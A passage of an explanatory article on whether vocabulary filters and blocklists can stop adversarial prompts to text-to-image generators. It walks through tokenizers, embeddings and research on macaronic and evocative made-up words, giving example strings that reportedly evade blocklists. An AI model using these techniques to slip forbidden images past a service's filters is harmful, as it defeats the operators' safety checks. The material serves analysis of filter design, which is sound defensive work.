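# Whether vocabulary filters can block adversarial prompts for text-to-image models

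## How does an image generator read a prompt, and what can a filter check?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's products alone generate 4 billion images a week. The companies that run these models forbid some kinds of picture, and many of them use a prompt filter, which is any check on the text of a prompt before the model generates an image. The simplest kind is a blocklist, a list of banned words, and the service rejects any prompt that contains one of them.

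Blocklists have a known weakness because image generators draw recognisable things from some strings that are in no dictionary. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) got pictures of birds from DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI model, with the string "uccoisegeljaros", which joins pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds. Nobody would think to ban that string in advance. One proposed fix is a vocabulary filter, which rejects any prompt containing a word that is not on a list of approved words. Whether this works depends partly on how a model turns text into a picture and partly on what ordinary people type.

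### From text to tokens

A neural network computes with numbers, so a small program called the tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word that the model treats as one unit, and each token has an entry in a fixed table. The best-documented case is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Its text half steers early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP's tokenizer, which lower-cases the text and has a table of 49,152 tokens. Common words have their own entries, so the prompt "a bird on a branch" becomes five tokens, while a rarer word is split into several.

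The method that decides which pieces get an entry is byte pair encoding. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it from data compression because translation programs kept meeting words that they had no entry for. It starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbours in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The documentation of a widely used software library, Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, has a toy case in which the whole body of text consists of "hug" (10 times), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting symbols are the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. Counting pairs gives these first three merges:

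| Merge | Times the pair occurs | The five words afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| u + g → ug | 20 | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| u + n → un | 16 | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| h + ug → hug | 15 | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |

The designer decides when to stop. The finished table holds the starting symbols plus one new symbol per merge.

The tokenizer splits a word that is not in the toy text by breaking it into characters and applying the merges in order. "Bugs" becomes b·ug·s, and the nonsense string "pughun" becomes p·ug·h·un. Neither causes an error, because the model receives only symbols from its vocabulary. A vocabulary filter whose approved list held the same five words would reject both strings, even though "bugs" is an ordinary word.

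Sennrich and colleagues note two small exceptions. A symbol can still be unknown if it is a character absent from the training text, or a fragment that was always merged into a longer one, such as "safeguar", which occurred only in "safeguard". They found no case of the second in testing. Later tokenizers solved the problem of unknown characters by starting from bytes, the 256 values computers use to store all text, so they can encode any string in any script. OpenAI's *CLIP tokenizer* code also works on bytes, and a comment in the code discusses how to avoid unknown tokens.

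The tokenizer's table cannot serve as an approved word list, because every string can be broken into entries from that table and the filter would reject nothing. A vocabulary filter therefore needs a separate list of whole words, and whether a word is on that list does not necessarily reflect what the model can do with it.

### From tokens to an embedding

A network called the text encoder turns the tokens into the numbers that steer image generation. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which adjust each token's numbers based on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the numbers for "branch" also reflect the bird.

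The result is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. CLIP produces both a sequence with a separate embedding for each token and a single summary embedding for the whole prompt, which it computes at a marker that ends the text. Since each position draws on the tokens before it, the summary can reflect every word of the prompt. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes Stable Diffusion as using the sequence. A filter that checks only the summary is therefore checking something closely related to the input that guides the image, but not that input itself.

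Similar meanings end up close together because of how CLIP was trained. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pictures with their captions from the internet and trained a picture encoder and a text encoder together, in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch, training pushed the embeddings of each picture and its own caption towards the same direction, and pushed the roughly one billion wrong pairings apart. This procedure doesn't use a dictionary, so a string's embedding depends on the pictures that its pieces accompanied.

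"Towards the same direction" has an exact meaning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings *a* and *b* point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to see the behaviour. Suppose "bird" had the embedding (4, 3), "sparrow" (3, 4) and "lorry" (−3, 4), all of length 5. Then:

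- bird and sparrow: (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- bird and lorry: (4×(−3) + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0/25 = 0

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect the value, so (8, 6) has a similarity of exactly 1 with (4, 3). Papers on CLIP often multiply the formula by a scale factor, as *Visually Guided Decoding* (2025) does, which stretches the scores without changing their order.

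CLIP is no longer the usual text encoder. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, trace a move from CLIP to T5, a Google text model, and most recently to large language models of the kind behind chatbots. The newer encoders are much bigger. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compares versions with 354 million parameters (adjustable numbers) for CLIP, 4.7 billion for T5, and 7 to 9 billion for the language models. T5 also uses a different tokenizer, Unigram, which starts with a large stock of pieces and discards the least useful. It always keeps the single characters, so it too can split any word written in characters it knows. Old and new systems alike therefore have no unknown words. They may well interpret an odd string differently, though, so a result from CLIP may not hold for a model steered by a language model.

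### From the embedding to a picture

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out the remaining steps for Stable Diffusion. Generation starts from random noise, in a compressed form of the image. At each step a denoising network estimates which part of the current state is noise, once with the prompt's embeddings and once without any text. The program then exaggerates the difference that the text makes:

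estimate used = estimate without text + α × (estimate with text − estimate without text)

Here α is a number greater than 1, and a larger α makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The program removes some of the estimated noise and repeats the process. After the last step, a decoder expands the result into pixels, which should show a bird on a branch.

The prompt enters this process only through its embeddings. The denoising network never receives letters or words, so it makes no difference to it whether "bird" or some other string put the embeddings where they are. A filter that works on words and a generator that works on embeddings are responding to different things, and adversarial prompts live in that gap. (An adversarial prompt is one written to get past a filter while still producing the picture that the filter should prevent.)

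### Where a service can check a request

A service can intervene at several points along this path. It can check the typed text with a blocklist or a vocabulary filter, which need only a list and a lookup. It can also pass the text to a trained classifier, a model that has learned from examples to tell permitted requests from forbidden ones, or measure how unlikely the text is under a language model (its perplexity). Once the text encoder has run, the service can compare the prompt's embedding with the embeddings of forbidden subjects and reject anything above a chosen cosine similarity. In the toy example, a service that prohibited birds could set the limit at 0.9 and catch "sparrow" without listing it. Finally, the service can check the finished picture before the user sees it.

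Large services combine these. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that assesses each request before it goes to the image generator, and a monitor that examines all input text and images as well as the output picture. Some systems also have a language model rewrite the prompt before encoding it. Zeng and colleagues found that generators trained on long captions do worse on short prompts, and that rewriting the prompts makes up for this. A service that rewrites prompts has two texts to check, the user's and the rewritten one, and an odd string in the first may be missing from the second.

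The two list-based filters differ in what happens to a word that nobody anticipated. A blocklist allows it, since it allows everything that is not banned. A vocabulary filter rejects it, since it rejects everything that is not approved. Staying with the service that prohibits birds, suppose its blocklist contains "bird" and its approved list leaves that word out:

- "A bird on a branch" fails both filters.
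- "A uccoisegeljaros on a branch" passes the blocklist and fails the vocabulary filter.
- "A lorry on a brigde", a harmless request with a typing error, also passes the blocklist and fails the vocabulary filter.
- "A small feathered animal with a beak" passes both, because every word in it is innocent.

The vocabulary filter works as its designers intend in the second case, but the same rule causes the unwanted result in the third, and it does nothing about the fourth. A trained classifier or a check on the embedding could in principle catch the description of the beaked animal, because both respond to more than single words, but they are less predictable than a word list. A lookup always gives the same result for the same word, and anyone can inspect the list, while it is hard to predict how a classifier will respond to a string unlike anything in its training data.

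### Two error rates

Judging a filter requires both its bypass rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts it lets through, and its false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate prompts it rejects. A filter could achieve a bypass rate of zero by rejecting every prompt, or a false positive rate of zero by accepting every prompt. A report that a vocabulary filter stopped every made-up word in a test is therefore incomplete without the filter's false positive rate.

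Even a low false positive rate can make a filter block more legitimate prompts than adversarial ones, because legitimate prompts are presumably far more common. If 1,000 of a million prompts were adversarial, a filter with a bypass rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% would block 900 adversarial prompts and 9,990 legitimate ones, or about eleven legitimate prompts for every adversarial one. At OpenAI's volume, if each image came from one request, a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 40 million wrongly refused requests a week.

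Bypass rates also need careful interpretation because a prompt can get past a filter without producing the prohibited picture. OpenAI ran its complete system on prompts that its staff had designed to produce forbidden images. The model generated a safe picture for 77.0% of the prompts, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. So only about one in seventy of the prompts that no check stopped produced a forbidden picture. These figures come from a fixed set of test prompts with automated labels. They do not separate blocks on the text from blocks on the image, so they do not show the prompt filter's own bypass rate.

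*CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of how safety checks handle culture-specific content, reports results for each stage separately. Its prompt filter let through 92.1% of the control prompts, which are worded more explicitly than the culture-specific ones. The image check built into one version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 let through 91.4%. Only 83.6% passed both, close to the 84% expected if the two checks erred independently, which is a reason to use both. Passing both checks does not prove that an attack succeeded, because an image check also passes pictures in which the forbidden content failed to appear. A made-up word defeats a blocklist only if it is missing from the list and the text encoder places it near the concept its author intended.

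## Why do some made-up words produce recognisable pictures?

On 31 May 2022 Giannis Daras, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Austin, announced on Twitter that DALL-E 2 had a secret language. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) wrote slightly more cautiously that the model "seems to have a hidden vocabulary" in which "Apoploe vesrreaitais" means birds. Within days, other researchers attacked the idea of a vocabulary, but the phrase did produce birds, which is what matters for a prompt filter.

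### The bird phrase

When a prompt called for writing inside the picture, DALL-E 2 often drew letters that looked like gibberish. Daras and Dimakis asked it for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then copied out the garbled lettering by eye and used parts of it as prompts. "Vicootes" gave vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave birds, so they suggested that the farmers were perhaps discussing birds that had got at their vegetables.

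They then tried the bird phrase in longer prompts. A request for a cartoon "apoploe vesrreaitais" gave cartoon birds. Running the farmer prompt again produced another phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which seemed to mean bugs. When they joined the two phrases with the word "eating", some pictures showed birds eating bugs. A picture of two whales talking about food contained the string "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", or something close to it, and using that string as a prompt gave pictures of seafood.

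Daras and Dimakis suspected that the text encoder gives "Apoploe vesrreaitais" an embedding close to that of "bird". The rest of the system works from embeddings, so it would then draw a bird for either prompt. This fits what they knew of DALL-E 2, which uses CLIP embeddings to guide image generation. But they could only submit prompts and look at the resulting pictures, so they could not measure the distance between the two embeddings.

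Daras and Dimakis reported that the effect was inconsistent. The bug phrase produced bugs in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. Some of the lettering they collected gave unrelated pictures when they typed it back in, and finding a string that worked took a lot of experimentation. The bird phrase was much more reliable, but it sometimes produced flying insects when they asked for a different artistic style, so "something that flies" describes its effect better than "bird" does. They looked for ordinary foreign words that the strings might be misspellings of and found none. They presented the work later that year at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

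### The dispute over a hidden vocabulary

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the London non-profit 80,000 Hours, replied that if DALL-E 2 really had a language, its words would keep their meaning from one prompt to the next. *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests* (Sankaran, 2022) reports that when Hilton added "3d render" to the bug phrase, the pictures showed things from the sea instead of bugs. Hilton also thought that Daras and Dimakis had just been lucky with the whales. That objection has some force, because a conversation can be about nearly anything. If the farmers' lettering had produced tractors or rain, those would have seemed sensible topics too.

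Hilton conceded it was "definitely weird" that the nonsense bird phrase produced birds every time. His best guess, quoted in Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*, was random chance, or just possibly that the phrase looks like the two-part Latin name of some bird or bug.

Daras answered with another example. The string "tiboer", which appeared in a picture of two men talking about soccer, produced pictures of sports about four times in ten when used as a prompt. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often an arbitrary string produces sports pictures. His stronger reply to critics was that a system that behaves unpredictably even one time in ten has a serious security problem. Someone trying to get past a filter can submit the same string repeatedly and needs it to work only once.

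Much of the argument conflated two claims that Bach (2022) separated in a thread on the day of the announcement. The first is that the lettering inside the pictures means something. Bach called that connection spurious, because the model assembles letters from fragments and produces different "secret words" every time. The second is that a meaningless string can repeatedly produce the same kind of picture. Bach accepted this, since random strings can point to consistent regions of the embedding space. A filter has to deal with such strings wherever they come from, so its design does not depend on whether the farmers' subtitles meant anything.

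Analytics India Magazine's *When AI has a secret language* reports a similar reaction from Rachael Tatman, a language technology educator, who found the paper a helpful reminder of how readily people see language in things. Aaron Snoswell, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, cautioned in ScienceAlert (2022) that only a handful of people had access to DALL-E 2, and that those who shared pictures on Twitter had picked them out of many. He added that the model has no way to reject a string it can't interpret, so every string produces some kind of picture. The newsletter article *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary* points out that a good picture from gibberish is therefore unsurprising. It is harder to explain why one string gives the same subject almost every time, another gives random subjects, and the bug phrase falls halfway between.

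### Shared tokens

The most useful explanation so far, which Millière offers only as possible and partial, is based on how CLIP's tokenizer splits rare words into pieces. Millière noticed that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" shares its opening tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of two bird families, the swifts and the weavers. If "Apoploe" divides into apo·plo·e, as *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* suggests it may, the word starts with the beginning of Apodidae followed by the beginning of Ploceidae. Captions that contain these names presumably accompany pictures of swifts and weavers, so training would tie the pieces to birds.

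Rapha Gontijo Lopes, a research scientist at Google Brain, tested the idea in reverse. He took the names of two groups of fish from Wikipedia, Actinopterygii and Placodermi, and prompted DALL-E 2 with "placoactin knunfidg". ScienceAlert reproduces his report that the model consistently drew fish. This is better evidence than the match with the bird families, because Gontijo Lopes chose fish before he saw a picture, while Millière already knew that the phrase gave birds when he looked for bird names. Biology has so many Latin names that a search will find a match for a great many strings. However, Gontijo Lopes's result comes from only one string, and he gave no count of the pictures.

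Tokens could also explain the bug phrase's half-and-half results. One suggestion on Twitter was that its tokens appear with bugs about half the time in the training data and with other animals the rest of the time. A string's embedding might also lie between those of two subjects. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, found that Stable Diffusion often blends two things when its input lies halfway between their embeddings.

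Snoswell did not think that tokens were the whole explanation. He noted that removing single characters from the gibberish seemed to corrupt the pictures in very specific ways. Tokens may still help explain this, because one missing letter can change how the tokenizer splits the rest of a word. He also noted that the strings did not always combine into a coherent scene. This is evidence against the idea that they form a language, but it is roughly what one would expect from strings only loosely tied to a subject.

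### Macaronic words

Daras and Dimakis had no way to choose a subject and then find a string for it. They had to collect strings and see what came out, which in Millière's view made their discovery a minor risk. His own experiments started from the subject. A macaronic word joins pieces of the words for one thing in several languages, and "uccoisegeljaros", the bird example from the previous section, can be read like this:

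| Piece | Taken from | Language |
|---|---|---|
| ucc | uccelli | Italian |
| oise | oiseaux | French |
| gel | Vögel | German |
| jaros | pájaros | Spanish |

The explanation is much the same as for Apodidae. Captions from the internet come in many languages, even when nobody meant to collect more than one, so a model can learn to link pieces of all four words with birds. The pieces in the made-up word therefore all point to the same subject. A person who knows the four languages could probably work out the meaning, but most people would see only gibberish.

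Millière lists nine further subjects, mostly things one could photograph, such as rabbits, cliffs and firefighters, but also education and exasperation. He also put macaronic words into English sentences, with some success. "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling" produced a lizard eating a butterfly. A blocklist that banned "lizard" and "butterfly" would allow this prompt because it contains neither word, but a vocabulary filter would reject it because "eidelucertlagarzard" is not a known word.

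One of his results complicates the token-based explanation. "Voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" also combine fragments of words for birds, but their fragments don't follow the splits that CLIP's tokenizer makes in those words. They produced pictures of birds just as well. The tokenizer splits each made-up word by its own rules, and the resulting pieces may differ from those it uses for "oiseaux" or "pájaros". The encoder must therefore be able to use a looser resemblance than an exact match of tokens.

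### Evocative words

Some made-up words contain no meaningful piece of any particular word, but produce recognisable pictures because they look like words from a certain domain. Millière calls these words evocative. Mock Latin in the style of species names gave pictures of living things, "Woldenbüchel" gave scenes like a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" gave an old Italian town. He found that invented medicine names, such as "vacyloraxin", were also easy to use this way. He attributes this to the model having learned which letter combinations are common among the words of a domain.

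Discover's *Made-Up Words Trick AI Text-To-Image Generators* compares Millière's made-up words with those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which also suggest pictures to a reader. The comparison suits evocative words better than macaronic ones. Carroll's "slithy toves" suggest pictures because they resemble English words, while the macaronic "falaiscoglieklippantilado" (a cliff) is unlikely to suggest anything to a reader who speaks only English.

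"Apoploe vesrreaitais" could itself be an evocative word. It has two parts and looks vaguely Latin, like a species name, and Hilton reluctantly offered this resemblance as a second guess. The resemblance and the tokens from the bird families may both contribute, and the 2022 experiments don't separate their effects.

Evocative words can suggest a village or an organism, but they give someone trying to get past a filter little control over exactly what appears. Millière could narrow the subject by mixing English into the mock Latin, so that "flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects and "watosus swimensis" produced animals that live in water. However, any English speaker can guess what those words mean, and a blocklist could look for their English roots. Millière therefore regards macaronic words as the more serious threat.

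### From one model to another

Millière tried some of his words on DALL-E mini as well. Despite its name, this is a quite different system from DALL-E 2, with other training data, another tokenizer and a method of drawing that does not use diffusion. Many macaronic words worked on both, which suggests that the effect does not depend on one model's quirks. Others went wrong:

| Made-up word | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
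|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | butterflies | butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | butterflies | mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | birds | houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | lizards | houses |
| Beaussoncour | a historic French town | portraits in a 17th-century French style |

The two butterfly words combine Italian, Spanish and German pieces. "Farpapmaripterling" also has a piece of the French "papillon" and puts the others in a different order, and on DALL-E mini it produces mushrooms. The houses looked French, as do the strings that produced them, so Millière suggests that the smaller model may have responded to the general look of the word rather than to the pieces inside it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because when a macaronic word fails to produce the intended picture, the result can still be counted as a success for evocative prompting.

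Millière suspects that larger models are more vulnerable because they learn stronger links between parts of words and pictures, in more languages. Some of his made-up words worked on DALL-E 2 but failed on the smaller DALL-E mini, and he saw no sign of the reverse. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two models, which differ in much more than size. Millière also says it is hard to predict how any given model will respond to a made-up word. Daras and Dimakis raised but did not answer the question of whether Imagen, a Google generator guided by a language model instead of CLIP, would have its own hidden vocabulary.

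### How often does it work?

Both 2022 papers rely on sample pictures, and neither reports a success rate. Daras and Dimakis come closest, giving "about half" for the bug phrase, but they do not say how many pictures they made. Millière says he did not hand-pick the pictures for his list of macaronic words, but he does not say how many words he tried before he had the list. A word that works in a few published samples might work nearly always or only fairly often, and the difference matters a lot when estimating how many such prompts a filter would have to stop.

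In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) gives counts for another kind of made-up word. Fraser tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model steered by CLIP, with 200 strings built from letter clusters that English speakers tend to associate with a meaning, such as the "cr" of "crash" and "crush" or the "oid" of "android", excluding any string found in an English dictionary. The comparison groups were 100 pronounceable random strings, 50 unpronounceable ones, and four words that Fraser expected to give consistent pictures. Those four were "goblin", "fungus", "mushroom" and "Crungus", a nonsense word that became famous in 2022 because several image generators drew the same distinctive creature for it.

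The model drew 16 pictures for each string, 5,664 in all. For every picture, Fraser used CLIP to find the most similar one among all the others. A string's score is the share of its 16 pictures whose closest match came from the same string. A score of 1 means each of the string's pictures is most similar to another picture from that string. If the strings had no influence on the pictures, the average score would be about 15/5,663, or 0.003.

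| Strings | Number | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words expected to be consistent | 4 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Built from suggestive clusters | 200 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Random, pronounceable | 100 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Random, unpronounceable | 50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Even the unpronounceable strings scored far above 0.003 on average, which supports Bach's remark that random strings can point to consistent regions. But this consistency was uneven. The median score was zero because, for at least half of those strings, no picture had its closest match among the string's other pictures, while one string, "wtxmtb", scored a perfect 1. Daras and Dimakis described a similar pattern, in which most gibberish does little but an occasional string is remarkably stable.

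The strings with suggestive clusters scored higher than the random pronounceable ones, and chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 100,000 such experiments. Fraser attributes the gap to sound symbolism. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because some of the strings begin with a complete English word. Fraser disqualified two strings with perfect scores, "crashor" and "groomus", for this reason. But Fraser kept "crashax", which produced off-road vehicles, and "broomix", which produced characters in the style of French and Belgian comics, as invented words even though they contain "crash" and "broom". Ordinary word pieces of the kind Millière describes could account for much of the effect.

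Two of the random strings also had perfect scores, and both turned out to be real words. "Gopis" are the milkmaids of Hindu tradition, and "Coxen" is part of the name of an Australian parrot. A string that looks like nonsense to some people may be an ordinary word to others, and a filter with a purely English word list would reject it.

Fraser's scores measure whether a string's pictures are consistent with each other. Nobody chose off-road vehicles first and then looked for a word that would produce them. Judging the threat to a filter requires knowing how often a word made for a particular subject produces that subject, and none of these three papers measures that.

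### The proposal to reject unknown words

Daras and Dimakis warned that gibberish might get past filters, but proposed only more research. Millière discusses several remedies. Developers could remove unwanted pictures from the training data, though he doubts this would be enough, because a capable model can combine harmless elements into a forbidden scene. A service could also check the generated image directly, or caption it and apply a blocklist to the caption. Captioning would bypass the made-up word, since a picture of a bird should produce a caption containing "bird" whatever the user typed.

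Millière then describes a "more radical" defence, a vocabulary filter with a comprehensive multilingual word list. He expects it to stop all made-up words, which is true almost by definition for whole words. He did not build or test such a filter.

The list has to be multilingual because people write prompts in many languages, and this makes it more work to maintain. A service that prohibited birds would have to leave out "uccelli", "oiseaux" and the word for birds in every other language the list covers, as well as the scientific name "Ploceidae". Otherwise a user could type the Italian word instead of the macaronic one.

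Millière's own objection is that the filter would significantly limit image generators for legitimate users, particularly when prompts contain proper names or typing errors, though he doesn't estimate how many prompts it would affect. His evocative words show why names are a problem. "Woldenbüchel" suggests a village because it resembles the names of real villages, and "vacyloraxin" suggests a medicine for the same reason. A lookup cannot distinguish an invented village name from a real one missing from the list. It would reject "Woldenbüchel", as intended, but also a request for a picture of someone's small home town if the town's name wasn't listed.

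## What do text encoders hold about strings that are not words?

Most of the evidence so far is pictures, which show a made-up word's effect only after the whole generator has processed it. Outsiders could not read DALL-E 2's embeddings, but anyone can read those of an open model, and several groups have used them to compare real words, made-up words and random letters.

### From random letters to real words

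In *Signal in Noise*, Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues (2022) compared 100,000 strings: 40,000 common English words, 20,000 pronounceable made-up words from an online generator, and 40,000 random strings with the same spread of lengths as the real words. They fed each string to CharacterBERT, a language model that builds an embedding from a word's letters instead of tokens. The model had been trained on nearly 40 gigabytes of Reddit posts.

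Chu and colleagues projected the 512-entry embeddings onto a two-dimensional map that keeps neighbours together. Real words and random strings gathered at opposite ends. The researchers drew a line from the random-string end, at 0, to the real-word end, at 1, and gave every string a position on it. The median position was 0.17 for random strings, 0.50 for made-up words and 0.75 for real words, though the groups overlapped. A different projection method gave the same order, with the groups somewhat closer together.

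A two-dimensional map can distort distances, so they also trained a classifier on the full embeddings of half the real words and half the random strings. It classified the other halves with 98.9% accuracy. They then tested it on the 20,000 made-up words, a kind of string it had not seen in training, and it classified 12,894 as real words and 7,106 as random strings. About three quarters of the real words it misclassified as random strings were compounds or words built with prefixes and suffixes, and about a fifth were foreign or dialect words such as "hibachi" and "doohickey". A short list of approved words might well omit the same words.

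The line measures how much a string resembles English, not what it means. The difference between concrete and abstract words, for instance, runs almost at right angles to it. A made-up word like "flought" can therefore lie close to real words without being tied to any subject. Even among random strings, those ending in "s" formed their own cluster, closer to the real words than most of the others, which Chu and colleagues attribute to the plural ending.

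CharacterBERT was not built to steer an image generator, and an encoder that works from tokens might give a rougher scale. CLIP provides some indirect evidence, though it concerns the model's image encoder. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-Biased Image Classification*, printed text in red across the middle of each of 274 photographs and checked whether CLIP's label changed. "Animal" changed the label 58% of the time. Two made-up words derived from it, "atipol" and "alipil", did so 27% and 28% of the time, and the random string "mzwxnmsczp" did so 18% of the time.

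The order is the same as in CharacterBERT, but this is weak evidence. The experiment used only four strings, and red letters across a photograph may change its label simply by covering part of it. If that covering effect explains the random string's 18%, the made-up words added only about ten percentage points. A changed label may also have nothing to do with animals.

### Sharp words and round words

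Made-up words are a concern for a filter when they evoke a particular thing, and resembling English is not enough to do that. Shape is one much-studied kind of content. When psychologists show people a spiky figure and a rounded one and ask which is "kiki" and which is "bouba", the great majority call the spiky one "kiki". Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, tested whether CLIP and Stable Diffusion show the same association.

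They built 648 made-up words of three syllables. Half use letters that people tend to find sharp, such as p, t, k, e and i, as in "kitaki". The other half use letters that people tend to find round, such as b, d, m, o and u, as in "bodubo". To find a direction in CLIP's space that stands for sharpness, they embedded ten adjectives like "spiky" and "jagged" and ten like "plump" and "curved", each inside a short prompt. They scaled every embedding to length 1, added up the sharp ones and subtracted the round ones:

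*w* = (sum of the sharp adjectives) − (sum of the round adjectives)

A made-up word's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and *w*, so a higher score means a stronger association with sharpness. For CLIP, the embedding comes from encoding the word as text. For Stable Diffusion, it is the average of CLIP's image embeddings for 50 pictures generated from the word.

They summarised the scores with a measure called AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sharp word scores higher than a randomly chosen round word, so guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1. They also tested three other image generators, with only one picture per word:

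| Model | Pictures per word | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (text only) | none | 0.77 |
| Stable Diffusion | 50 | 0.74 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 1 | 0.63 |
| GALIP | 1 | 0.62 |
| Kandinsky | 1 | 0.59 |

All five scores are above chance, and the last three may be lower partly because of the noise in a single picture. DeepFloyd-IF uses T5 as its text encoder, so the effect is not limited to generators steered by CLIP. Encoders also don't seem to need pictures to learn the association. Among four encoders trained only on text, the two larger ones showed it and the two smaller ones were close to chance.

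Alper and Averbuch-Elor also showed people pairs of Stable Diffusion's pictures and asked them to match the pictures to two made-up words. People were right 73% of the time for "kiki" and "bouba", but only 55% of the time for other pairs of words. A statistical adjustment for differences between participants and questions raises these figures to 89% and 78%. The unadjusted figures matter more for a filter because they better show whether someone looking at a picture would recognise what the word was meant to evoke, and at 55% they mostly would not. The association is clear on average across hundreds of words and dozens of pictures, but faint in any single picture.

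In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) doubt that there is any association between made-up words and shapes. They used a test closer to those psychologists use with people, showing pairs of shapes to two versions of CLIP. In many pairs, the shapes differed only in whether curved or straight lines joined the same points. CLIP succeeded if its top-scoring word fitted the shape for both members of a pair. It did so about 80% of the time with real adjectives, but was mostly at chance with made-up words, where it tended to pick the same few words whatever the shape.

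Verhoef and colleagues' earlier study, *What does Kiki look like?* (2024), was slightly more favourable. Its results for CLIP and GPT-4o depended on the test, and it found no effect in two other models. By contrast, *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) reports that models which accept audio as well as text give extra weight in their later layers to the sounds that people find meaningful. This finding concerns internal processing and doesn't establish that the models would draw the right shape.

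Kouwenhoven and colleagues think the 2023 method picks up regularities in one language's vocabulary rather than a link between sound and shape as such. They report that a replication with Japanese models failed, even though Japanese speakers show the kiki-bouba effect very strongly. The sound "p" counts as sharp in these experiments, but Japanese has words like "pocha-pocha", which means chubby.

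This dispute matters more to psychologists than to anyone designing a filter. If an encoder has learned that English words with certain letters tend to mean round things, a made-up word with those letters carries some meaning, though very little, wherever the regularity came from. Sharp or round is only one property of an object, and nobody could reliably get a forbidden picture from it. Alper and Averbuch-Elor also found some made-up words that resembled a real English word and produced something like the real object. These words are more worrying, and they fit Millière's results with pieces of words for birds and butterflies.

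### Points that belong to no word

A made-up word can only work if the generator does something sensible with an embedding that no real word has. Matsuhira and colleagues tested this without using any made-up words. They took pairs of common nouns, embedded "a photo of a ..." with each noun, and mixed the two embeddings in a chosen proportion *r*:

*e* = *r* × (embedding with noun A) + (1 − *r*) × (embedding with noun B)

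They then gave *e* to Stable Diffusion in place of a prompt and generated ten pictures. A pair counted as blended if at least two of the ten showed both things, according to an automatic check based on CLIP. They did this for 1,000 pairs, spread over nine proportions. These are five of the nine, with the overall figure:

| Proportion of noun A | Pairs | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 14% |
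| 0.3 | 112 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 116 | 62% |
| 0.7 | 125 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 113 | 26% |
| All nine proportions | 1,000 | 39% |

For example, some pictures generated from the point halfway between "armour" and "spider" showed a spider with armour. So a point in the embedding space that belongs to no word can still affect what a picture shows, and moving the point changes the result gradually. The percentages are only as reliable as the automatic check, which can detect things in an abstract picture that a person would not see. The experiment also differs from a real attack because Matsuhira and colleagues set the embedding's numbers directly, whereas a user can only type, and there may be no string whose embedding lies at a given midpoint.

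The same paper also generates pictures from made-up words such as "calve", which it treats as lying between "calf" and "cave". With 242 such words, between 55% and 71% of the results were blends, depending on the method. However, Matsuhira and colleagues had replaced CLIP's text encoder with one they had trained specifically to place made-up words near real words that sound similar. They also left out made-up words that did not fall roughly midway between two nouns. The result therefore shows what Stable Diffusion does when given such embeddings, but it is not evidence of where an ordinary text encoder would place made-up words.

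### How language models read gibberish

Many newer image generators use a language model as their text encoder, so it would help to know how language models interpret strings that are not words. Recent studies have had different results, mostly because they use very different strings.

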